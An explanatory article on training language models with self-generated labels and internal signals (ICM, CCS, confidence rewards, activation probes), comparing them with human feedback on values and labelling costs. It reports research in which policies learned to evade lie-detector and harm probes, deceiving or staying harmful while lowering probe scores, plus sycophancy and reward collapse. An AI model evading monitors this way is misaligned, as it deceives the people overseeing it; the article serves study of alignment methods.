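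The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every falsehood and 0 to every truth also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the better result, although they also outlined a way to tell which end means "true" without labels.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The data sets tested sentiment, topic, reading and common sense, not values. One result suggested that activations can be more reliable than answers. Adding a series of wrong answers to the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

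CCS did poorly when Wen and colleagues tested it on values. It had to pick the more helpful and harmless of two answers, and it was right 53% of the time, even with the best layer and the better of the two directions. One explanation is that many properties besides truth flip between the two versions of a question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference, the wording, and then implicitly relies on the next most prominent one being the knowledge sought. This is a problem of salience, meaning how readily a model picks out a concept when no examples show which concept is meant.

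### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues' method of unsupervised elicitation keeps the rule against contradictions and adds a more demanding test. The algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with text and not activations. Each item xᵢ is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label yᵢ is True or False. The base model sees the claim after many other claims with their labels, and ICM records the probability it gives to each label as the next piece of text. A good set of labels D is one in which the model can guess every label from the others:

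P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

This is mutual predictability. It is never above zero, and it is close to zero when the labels all seem to follow one concept that the model recognises. The second ingredient, I(D), counts logical contradictions between pairs of labels. For comparisons, the rule is that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. For questions of fact, two different answers cannot both be correct. The overall score is

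U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against contradictions. Wen and colleagues began with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30, because a high value made the search reject too many labels.

Four statements about harm illustrate the score. Two concern unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. Hacking a unit test means getting the code to pass without doing what it is meant to do.

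- x₁: lying does less harm than honesty
- x₂: honesty does less harm than lying
- x₃: hacking unit tests does less harm than writing correct code
- x₄: writing correct code does less harm than hacking unit tests

There are 16 ways to label four statements True or False. The rule against contradictions requires x₁ and x₂ to have opposite labels, and likewise x₃ and x₄, which leaves four ways. To see how to choose among these by predictability, suppose the base model gives each label the probability shown below, given the other three labels. These probabilities are invented.

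| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True | False | True | False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False | True | True | False | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
| True | False | False | True | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
| True | True | True | True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

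The two mixed labellings score badly because they combine a preference for honesty with a preference for cheating, or the reverse, so the labels on one pair do little to predict those on the other. The labelling Wen and colleagues want, in the first row, and its mirror image, in the second, are both free of contradictions, and each follows a single idea. The first scores higher because the base model has already learned what "harmless" means and assigns a higher probability to that label for honesty and correct code. CCS had no such information for choosing between its two directions.

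The last row shows why predictability is not enough by itself. After a run of claims all marked True, a language model tends to predict another True, so giving every claim the same label makes the labels easy to predict. The two conflicting pairs each count twice in I(D), once in each order, for a penalty of 4. With α at 50, that penalty is too small to change the outcome in this example. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising U(D) left many contradictions, so they made the search repair them directly.

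No computer could try every labelling of a thousand items, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It picks about eight items, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another item, favouring those logically linked to items it has already labelled, and gives it whichever label the model finds more probable in view of the rest. It can also return to an old item and relabel it.
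3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it considers only the consistent ways of labelling that pair and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T).

The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad moves early to avoid getting stuck. The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. With Wen and colleagues' settings, ICM accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% of the time at the thousandth. The number of starting labels is a compromise. With none, the model has no context and labels almost at random, but labelling every item at random tends to trap the search in a poor solution. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong in a test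 on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search corrected early mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also tested the search without the consistency rule. On TruthfulQA, the results were only moderately worse and the search seldom gave every item the same label, but on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness it almost always did. The rule is therefore essential for the value comparisons that a reward model needs. But consistency alone cannot determine the right labels. With 1,000 pairs of opposite claims, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings are free of contradictions, and only predictability can distinguish between them. Wen and colleagues consider predictability more important than consistency.

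Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on the finished labels instead of human ones, then used it for ordinary reinforcement learning. Hundreds of labelled long conversations would not fit into one prompt, so for these they fine-tuned the model on the examples instead. The base model labelled everything once, and the researchers split the items into groups. They then trained a copy of the model on all the groups but one, had it relabel the remaining group, and settled contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction. Repeating this made the labels consistent with one another.

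ICM reached 68% on the comparisons where CCS reached 53%. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, cautions that the method gives people limited control over how the model behaves. Written principles could add some control if ICM were used to label which of two answers follows a principle more closely. ICM would be a different kind of judge, because its labels have to fit together across the whole data set.

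### Rewarding confidence and agreement

A simpler method takes one prompt at a time and rewards the policy for being sure of its answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) sets out the main formulas. Suppose an answer y has L tokens. Let pₜ be the policy's probability distribution over the vocabulary at step t, and let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

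| Signal | Reward for answer y | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/L) Σₜ KL(u ‖ pₜ) | The model is more often right when its predictions are far from uniform |
| Negative entropy | −(1/L) Σₜ H(pₜ) | The model is more often right when its predictions are less spread out |
| Average log-probability | (1/L) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | Answers the model finds likely are more often right |
| Majority vote | 1 if y has the most common final answer among N samples, otherwise 0 | Separate attempts agree on right answers more often than on wrong ones |
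| Cluster vote | The share of samples that mean the same as y | The same, for answers grouped by meaning |

Entropy, H(pₜ) = −Σ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) over all tokens v, measures how spread out a prediction is. In a vocabulary of only two tokens, if the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 and self-certainty is 0. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, entropy falls to 0.33 and self-certainty rises to 0.51. At 0.99 and 0.01, entropy is 0.06 and self-certainty is 1.61.

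For a vocabulary of V tokens, KL(pₜ ‖ u) = log V − H(pₜ), so negative entropy is the divergence used for self-certainty with its arguments swapped, apart from a constant. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes negative entropy as a reverse divergence and self-certainty as a forward one. The difference matters when a policy is already confident, because negative entropy cannot exceed 0, while self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight and keeps growing as unlikely tokens become less likely.

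None of these formulas includes a term for what the answer says. When the person asks for an opinion on a weak poem, a policy might praise it in stock phrases, predicting each word with near certainty. Honest criticism could take many forms, which could leave the policy less sure of each word. All three confidence rewards would then favour the praise. They would favour honesty only if the policy were more confident when honest, and its confidence in a phrase may reflect only how common the phrase is.

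Majority voting compares answers by their final result, regardless of wording. The policy answers the same mathematics problem several times, a program extracts the final number from each attempt, and the most common number becomes the label. If five of eight attempts end in 12 and the others end in three different numbers, the five get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Many researchers then train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Each answer of 12 therefore gets +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29, so training makes 12 more likely whether or not it is correct. If all eight attempts had agreed, the differences would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

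He et al. show that fully optimising the policy for the majority vote, with the usual KL penalty of weight β, multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and each round starts from the policy the last one produced, an answer that the policy gives 62.5% of the time rises to 82% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. Real training moves more slowly but in the same direction. He et al. show that confidence rewards also sharpen the policy's initial preferences, which helps when those preferences are mostly right. In their experiments, sharpening the preferences too far led to collapse, where the reward keeps rising while the quality of answers falls sharply.

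All of these methods were designed for tasks with a definite answer. He and colleagues limit their study to such tasks, experiment on mathematics, and observe that many general tasks lack suitable criteria for voting. Voting requires a way to extract each answer and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Eight replies to the question "Should I tell my friend her poem is weak?" would probably all differ in wording. A program could group them by meaning, as the cluster vote does, but somebody must decide which differences count. If two replies both recommend candour, one kindly and one brutally, they might belong in the same group when the concern is honesty but in different groups when it is kindness. The largest group is also not necessarily the best, because several replies can be good, depending on the friend.

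Voting becomes possible again if the model chooses between two fixed labels. For one of their baselines, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4o ten times which of two answers was better and took the majority vote. Each vote is a judgement of quality, so the method is a form of AI judging. Repeating the question reduces the randomness in the judge's verdicts but does not correct any consistent bias.

### Scoring an answer from the inside

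Developers can also train a linear probe on labelled examples, as most work that uses activations as a reward does. A developer runs some harmful and some harmless answers through the model and fits a probe that gives the harmful ones high scores. An even simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the harmless answers from those of the harmful ones, and measure how far a new answer's activations lie in that direction. The developer then uses the score as a penalty in training. Both methods rely on outside judgement, from people or a stronger model, to label the examples, but nobody labels the answers the policy writes during training.

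A linear probe resembles the final layer of a reward model. Developers usually train the whole of a reward model, but fitting a probe leaves the language model unchanged and sets only one weight for each activation. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is an advantage, because a large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which will fail on new answers. A simple probe has less freedom and relies on concepts that the language model already represents. Probes can also learn from few examples. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on science answers rather than on values, using probes fitted to a model with 1.7 billion parameters to check the answers against rubrics. The probes scored 0.805 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy after training on 100 questions, and 0.834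 after 1,000.

An accurate probe can still make a useless reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training models to write practice tasks, found that some probes classified held-out examples well but gave nearly the same score to everything the current policy produced. Training on those scores had almost no effect because they differed so little, as happens when every vote agrees.

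It also matters which model's activations the probe measures. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which training can lower a probe-based penalty. The policy can write different answers, or its activations can change so that the same answer gets a lower score. Both can happen if training backpropagates through the probe into the policy's weights. If training treats the score as a plain number, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, it directly encourages only different answers, although the activations still shift as the policy changes. If developers instead run the answers through a frozen copy of the original model and apply the probe there, the policy can change its score only by changing what it writes.

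According to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that penalising a probe's predictions during training can make a model less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell people what they want to hear. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant can answer truthfully or deceptively. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the assistant's notes record that it recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated annotators preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the probe missed the lie, and usually preferred the truth when the probe caught it.

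Training on these labels with DPO consistently kept deception below 25% at realistic probe accuracy. GRPO, which lets the policy explore new answers, produced an honest policy if the probe detected enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Otherwise, the policy could learn to evade the probe and deceive more than 85% of the time.

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check the claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, and trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts. During training, one pair of probes flags a doubtful claim, and the model being trained then keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes, applied to a frozen copy of the original model, score the retraction or correction. The researchers multiply that score by the original model's written ratings for legibility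 and relevance.

The full system made 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, mostly because answers were checked as the model wrote them. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more cautious after retractions and corrections were inserted into the text, and 13 came from the claims they fixed. The remaining 10 came from the trained policy writing without these checks. Its answers still contained about 63 checkable claims each, so it did not reduce hallucinations by claiming less. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded these results, so any kind of error it tends to miss would affect both.

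Prasad and colleagues compared probes with a model acting as judge. They sampled 256 possible corrections for each hallucination and had either the probes or Gemma itself, which gave written ratings from 1 to 10, choose the best. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about which corrections were good that its written ratings did not reflect. However, part of the gap may come from training, because the probes had learned from Gemini's labels and Gemma's ratings had not. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also describes a reward drawn from inside the model, using attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier text, to discourage hallucination. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) describes using activations to help choose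 among several sampled answers to reasoning problems.

The most direct test on values is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which used probes as the only signal for better behaviour. The researchers started with two models that complied with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers. With a single probe, the loss for each token of a new answer is max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's score and positive values indicate harm. A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the loss, and one that scores below −1 adds nothing. A KL penalty on ordinary requests limited other changes.

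Training adjusted the policy through the probe's score, so the policy could lower its loss by shifting its activations while still giving harmful answers. This happened when the probe stayed fixed. Refitting the probe to the changing model after every update made harmful answers much rarer and gave a better balance between safety and general ability than DPO did on the same amount of data. However, the trained models seldom refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one explained that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This answer is harmless but neither helpful nor candid, and the probe's labels did not call for candour. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, probes for deception made the model less likely to contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure.

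Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with a simpler reward. They took the direction between average harmful and harmless activations in a frozen copy of the starting model, and used it to score answers in reinforcement learning. The trained model was less harmful than models trained with the continually refitted probes they tested, at the same level of general ability. This fixed direction probably worked because it was applied to the activations of a model that never changed. The fixed probe that failed in the other study measured the activations of the model in training, which could shift to avoid it.

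Fel and colleagues also used activations to counter preference labels that favour flattery overall, even though no single example looks sycophantic. Without changing the labels, they found a direction in the activations that corresponds to sycophancy and penalised the policy according to how strongly its preference for one answer over another changed as the activations moved along that direction. This discouraged the model from preferring an answer because it was flattering, but left it able to recognise flattery. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method reduced sycophancy while preserving general abilities.

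## Do self-generated labels match human labels on questions of value?

To test whether self-generated labels can replace human ones, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, changing only the source of the labels, and have people judge how each copy behaves. Lee and colleagues came close to this design when they compared AI feedback with human feedback. They used PaLM 2 models from 2023, which newer models have long surpassed, but they had people judge the results. Later tests of self-generated labels have often relied on another model or a fixed answer key instead.

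### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee and colleagues set three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one. For each task, they trained two reward models of the same size on an existing collection of preference pairs. One learned from the original human labels, and the other from labels that a large version of PaLM 2 gave to the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy much smaller than the PaLM 2 labeller.

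AI labels and human labels worked about equally well for training models to write summaries and helpful answers. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful answers, and neither figure differs significantly from a tie. The policy trained on AI labels beat the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful answers, compared with 73% and 64% for the policy trained on human labels. Both policies wrote longer responses than the starting model, but still beat it after a correction for length. On another data set, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy improved meaningfully after that correction.

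For harmlessness, evaluators rated each answer separately, because many pairs of answers were equally safe. They rated 88% of answers harmless for the model trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. Harmful answers were half as common with AI labels as with human ones, a statistically significant difference. However, the rating did not measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

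The policies trained on human and self-generated labels did equally well on summaries and helpfulness, even though the labels often differed. With the best prompts, the large judge model agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Human annotators agree with one another on about 73% to 77% of summary pairs, although Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator was confident.

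Random disagreement of this kind does limited damage. Suppose 73% of the labels on a pair favour one answer, and random errors then flip 10% of all the labels. The share falls to 68% and the gap in score that the reward model learns falls from 1 to 0.77, but the same answer stays ahead. In line with this, a judge as small as the policy agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, yet the policy it trained beat the starting model almost as often as the one trained by the large judge. In a separate test, more accurate labels produced a significantly better policy, but that test compared only two policies. A consistent bias is more dangerous than random error. If a third of the labels for the leading answer were flipped and none of the others, the lead would disappear.

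The tie with human labels was found with the large judge. Lee and colleagues did not directly compare policies trained with a judge no bigger than the policy against those trained on human labels. The small judge seems competitive on indirect evidence, because policies trained on its direct scores beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on human labels did, and won 74% of the time on summaries. They did not test the small judge on harmlessness, so the 88% rate on that task is evidence about a stronger model's labels, not self-generated ones.

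### When the model labels its own training pairs

Wen and colleagues tested ICM, their method of searching for labels that predict one another, without the stronger judge. They used Alpaca, a public collection of requests that each come with two answers, and the base model Llama 3.1 70B decided which answer was more helpful and harmless. The model agreed with the reference verdict on 68.0% of test pairs when it learned from ICM's labels and on 65.5% when it learned from human labels. The test set has 933 pairs, so the gap is about 23 pairs, and the sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 percentage points.

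The human training labels in this test were also cheap, with one annotator per pair, whereas the reference verdicts came from a majority vote among four people. For comparison, any two of InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. If each annotator picks the more popular answer with probability p and makes mistakes independently, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, and p is about 0.84. A single annotator would then get about one label in six wrong, and a majority of three about one in 14. ICM therefore beat noisy human labels by a small margin, and paying for several opinions on each pair might have reversed the result.

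Wen and colleagues also found that ICM matched the benchmarks' reference labels on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Only TruthfulQA relates to a value, and that result has a flaw. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who re-examined ICM in 2026, point out that its consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the reference labels. Answers to the same question had to be given the same label if their reference labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all false. The rule forces the model to mark all four true or all four false, so labelling one correctly makes the other three correct too.

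In the most ambitious test, a full training run, Wen and colleagues had the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs using ICM. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels for the same pairs, then used the reward models to train two assistants with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The assistants performed equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

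Chat and safety are the categories closest to values, so the result there is encouraging for ICM. But the assistants' scores were equal only on average across this mix of prompts, and a mix with more coding would have favoured human labels. The scores also came from a production reward model built for Claude 4 Opus, not from people. If that model overrates an agreeable style, the assistant that adopted the style more fully would score higher, and readers could not detect this bias from the scores alone.

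The reward models themselves were less evenly matched. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues traced the difference to two hard parts of the test, difficult chat questions and mathematics. Most of the reward models did little better than chance on these, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. However, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on only 512 human labels by 6%.

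These results are more modest than those in the first version of the work, which used smaller models. In that version, Wen and colleagues wrote that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku "outperforms" its human-supervised counterpart. Its reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench against 72.2%, and the assistant won 60% of direct comparisons, again with a production reward model as the grader. The labels came from an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, because of what Wen and colleagues called an oversight. Both assistants were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised one. With the move to Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM's average score on RewardBench rose from 69% to 79%, but the score from training on human labels rose by more.

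Wen and colleagues still expect self-generated labels to outperform human labels once models are much better than people at a task. Their example is guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, and the model with ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time. People are bad at this task, but the correct answers are on record. For questions of value, the answer key usually consists of people's judgements, so a model can surpass a single annotator, but there is no obvious way to show that it has surpassed them all.

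### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to explicitly moral questions, using four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The first test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements from crowdworkers. A typical question is whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice. ICM's labels agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model. Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels slightly outperformed models fine-tuned on human labels in three of four cases.

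The second test, ETHICS, sorts its questions by moral framework. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were typical in being uneven.

| Framework | Example of a claim to judge | Base model | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat was clearly wrong | 65% | 86% |
| Deontology (duties and exemptions) | Not being in the mood for a meeting is a reasonable excuse for not preparing | about 58% | about 80% |
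| Justice | Someone who cleans the boss's house every day deserves a new car from her | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism | A game is more pleasant when a little brother giggles than when it tires him out for a nap | 52% | 60% |

Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on the utilitarian questions, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 76% to 82% on the utilitarian questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difficulty of weighing consequences across several people. However, the example in the table only requires judging which of two pleasant afternoons is more pleasant, and a model could get this wrong because the difference is slight and partly a matter of taste.

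On ETHICS, models fine-tuned on human labels did better than ICM's raw labels, but the gap closed on most tasks after Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned base models on ICM's labels. The comparison is confounded because the models fine-tuned on human labels were chat models, whose different earlier training could have helped or hindered them.

A third test measured social bias using 8,094 statements that people of a given nationality, religion, income or other identity have, or should have, a particular human right. ICM made errors on 4.1% of them, compared with 9.85% for chat models and 11.97% for base models given no examples. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test a model trained on human labels here, so the result cannot show whether human or self-generated labels are better. The test measures how consistently a model affirms each right, so a program that marked every statement True would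 make no errors. ICM's low error rate could therefore reflect better judgement of human rights claims, or its tendency to give every statement the same label when it has no consistency rule, or both.

The accuracy figures on Norm Bank and ETHICS measure agreement with human labels. Norm Bank is meant as a record of what its participants thought, not as a standard of right and wrong. ETHICS uses labels from annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and excludes ambiguous items. A score of 96% therefore means that a model can predict what these people agreed on in fairly clear cases. If a model's labels reflected a moral consideration that the annotators had missed, its score would fall. When self-generated labels score higher than one annotator's labels on such a test, it is most likely because they predict the consensus better than one person does.

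A model that judges a case correctly may also still act badly. It might mark "It is dishonest to call a weak poem brilliant" as True and then call a user's weak poem brilliant, because the judgement and the answer come from different prompts. ICM's labels could help reduce this inconsistency if a developer turned them into a reward, as Wen and colleagues did for their assistant. Alizadeh and colleagues studied only classification, so their results are about moral knowledge that a reward could use.

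### Values that differ between groups

Many questions of value have no single consensus to predict. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to label examples of what a group thinks, such as the public of one country or the supporters of one American party. They put the labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them, and asked the model to predict the group's answer to a new question or to write an answer that the group would recognise as its own. For comparison, they used the same examples with golden labels, which record each group's majority view.

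| Task for Llama 3.1 70B | ICM's labels | Golden labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the majority opinion in a country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Predict the majority opinion by party affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Choose the answer that suits a type of user | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Write a political answer that represents a group (scored out of 5 by a model) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Compared with a prompt without examples, ICM's labels raised accuracy substantially for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. Accuracy also rose for Democrats and Republicans, but not for Independents. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method helps least where the pretraining text contains little about a group, and targeted human labels may be the better choice there. Model size also mattered. On the country questions,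 only the largest of six models fully matched golden labels, and for the smallest, OLMo-3-7B, ICM's examples made results worse on three of the four tasks.

To test whether coherence matters, Mahbub and colleagues randomly altered ICM's labels to produce a set that was equally accurate but much less coherent. With these labels as examples, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points on both opinion surveys. On the country questions, the incoherent examples were no better than no examples. ICM's mistakes seem to do less harm than random ones, perhaps because they still fit a recognisable outlook. But real annotators' mistakes are not purely random either, so this experiment does not show that ICM's labels are better than equally accurate human ones.

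### How much the labels matter

All of these comparisons assume that worse labels would have produced a worse result. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. Depending on the data set, this recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones.

On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with golden labels. The example presumably shows the model what the task looks like and how to answer, and the model then applies its existing concept of "helpful and harmless". In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with golden labels. The mathematical task was therefore the better test of label quality, and ICM's small win over human labels on Alpaca is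 weak evidence that its labels were good.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that a simple procedure did almost as well as golden labels. The model labels some examples, then the researchers remove contradictions between the labels and put the results into the prompt for the next round. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap to golden labels with prompting, and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. The procedure doesn't search for the most mutually predictable labels, as ICM does, so the results cast doubt on the need for ICM's more elaborate algorithm. But they support the broader claim that a base model has already learned a great deal about common values.

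Wen and colleagues had found, by contrast, that ICM's labels worked substantially better than randomly altered labels of equal accuracy. A flaw in the prompts may explain part of the conflict. The original prompts ended with a stray space. Llama normally attaches a space to the start of the next word, so a trailing space makes it more likely to produce a number next. When Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space, accuracy improved a little for prompts with no examples and more for prompts with randomly labelled examples. The baselines in the original experiments were therefore probably too low.

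Human supervision gained the advantage when there was more of it. Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for Alpaca and mathematics from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy with golden labels rose by around ten percentage points. The self-labelling methods gained less, usually nothing, or their accuracy fell to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once and keeping the labels fixed prevented the fall but brought no improvement. The likely reason is that a model can learn something new from a large set of outside labels, whereas its own labels can only draw out what it already knows. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size, so it could conceivably do better.

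They tried to reproduce ICM on a small scale, using the published code and settings they confirmed with the original team. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. Stopping the search when accuracy peaks would not be fair, because finding the peak requires reference labels, and the method is supposed to work without them.

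This failure does not affect all of the results. The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant relied on the fine-tuning variant of ICM, not the search that failed here. Alizadeh and colleagues, a separate team, got high agreement from ICM on moral questions, and Lee and colleagues did not use ICM at all. But the failed run used Alpaca, the same data set on which ICM directly outperformed human preference labels, so another team needs to repeat that result before anyone relies on it.

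For familiar values such as harmlessness, and with a few thousand training examples, a capable base model's own labels can do about as well as human labels. This narrower finding is the best supported and depends less on any one algorithm, but the evidence for it so far comes from convenient data. When *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on sorting political statements by factual accuracy, most sorted them by political leaning instead.

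## What does each signal cost?

Self-generated labels are much cheaper than human labels, which is a strong reason to use them if they do about as well on familiar values. But developers also have to pay for the computation to generate and score answers, and self-generated signals save much less on the work of checking that the signal means what the developer intended. People still have to do that checking, because a model trained on a signal that means something else can do damage.

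### The price of a label

At 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, which makes AI labelling more than ten times cheaper. They assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4 would read 830 tokens and write 61 tokens of reasoning, once for each order of the two answers:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The cost of the human label is based on Google Cloud's annotation rate of about $0.11 per 50 words, applied to a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. The paper's cost estimate leaves out training the annotators, the higher pay of experts and setting up the AI labeller. It also doesn't show what the paper's own experiments cost, since PaLM 2 did the labelling in those.

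In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reported a much wider gap at the Chinese company Tencent. They collected nine answers to each prompt, which gives 36 pairs to compare. Labelling a prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and "approximately ¥150" with people. However, their stated price of ¥6.3 per pair for three annotators would bring the human cost to ¥227, and they do not explain the difference. Human labelling cost about 470 times as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the lower figure and about 710 times as much on the higher one.

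Labelling a pair of answers with a model now costs one to two cents. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-32B as judge and paid $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, including the cost of writing the answers. Their figure for a human-labelled pair, $1.30, comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. It is the workers' total pay, at least $60,000, divided by the number of samples.

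Simpler judgements cost less. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label to classify TikTok comments as hate speech or not.

Expert judgements cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons of legal work and 1,539 rubric scores from 51 lawyers. It values their time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement, counting law firm time at $1,000 an hour and other lawyers' time at $125. This is an estimate of what the time was worth rather than the amount paid, because some of the lawyers worked for free.

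Market rates give a similar figure. *AI Trainer Salary*, from Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, gives a range of $75 to $200 an hour, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes a few who earn far more. The investment research site Sacra estimates that workers receive 60–70% of what Mercor's clients pay, so a client pays about $14 to $17 for an expert on $100 an hour to spend six minutes comparing two answers. Writing an answer costs more. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that experts earned $100 an hour to answer questions for OpenAI that took about two hours each, or $200 per answer.

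Usable human labels can also cost more than the advertised price. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only the reliable workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

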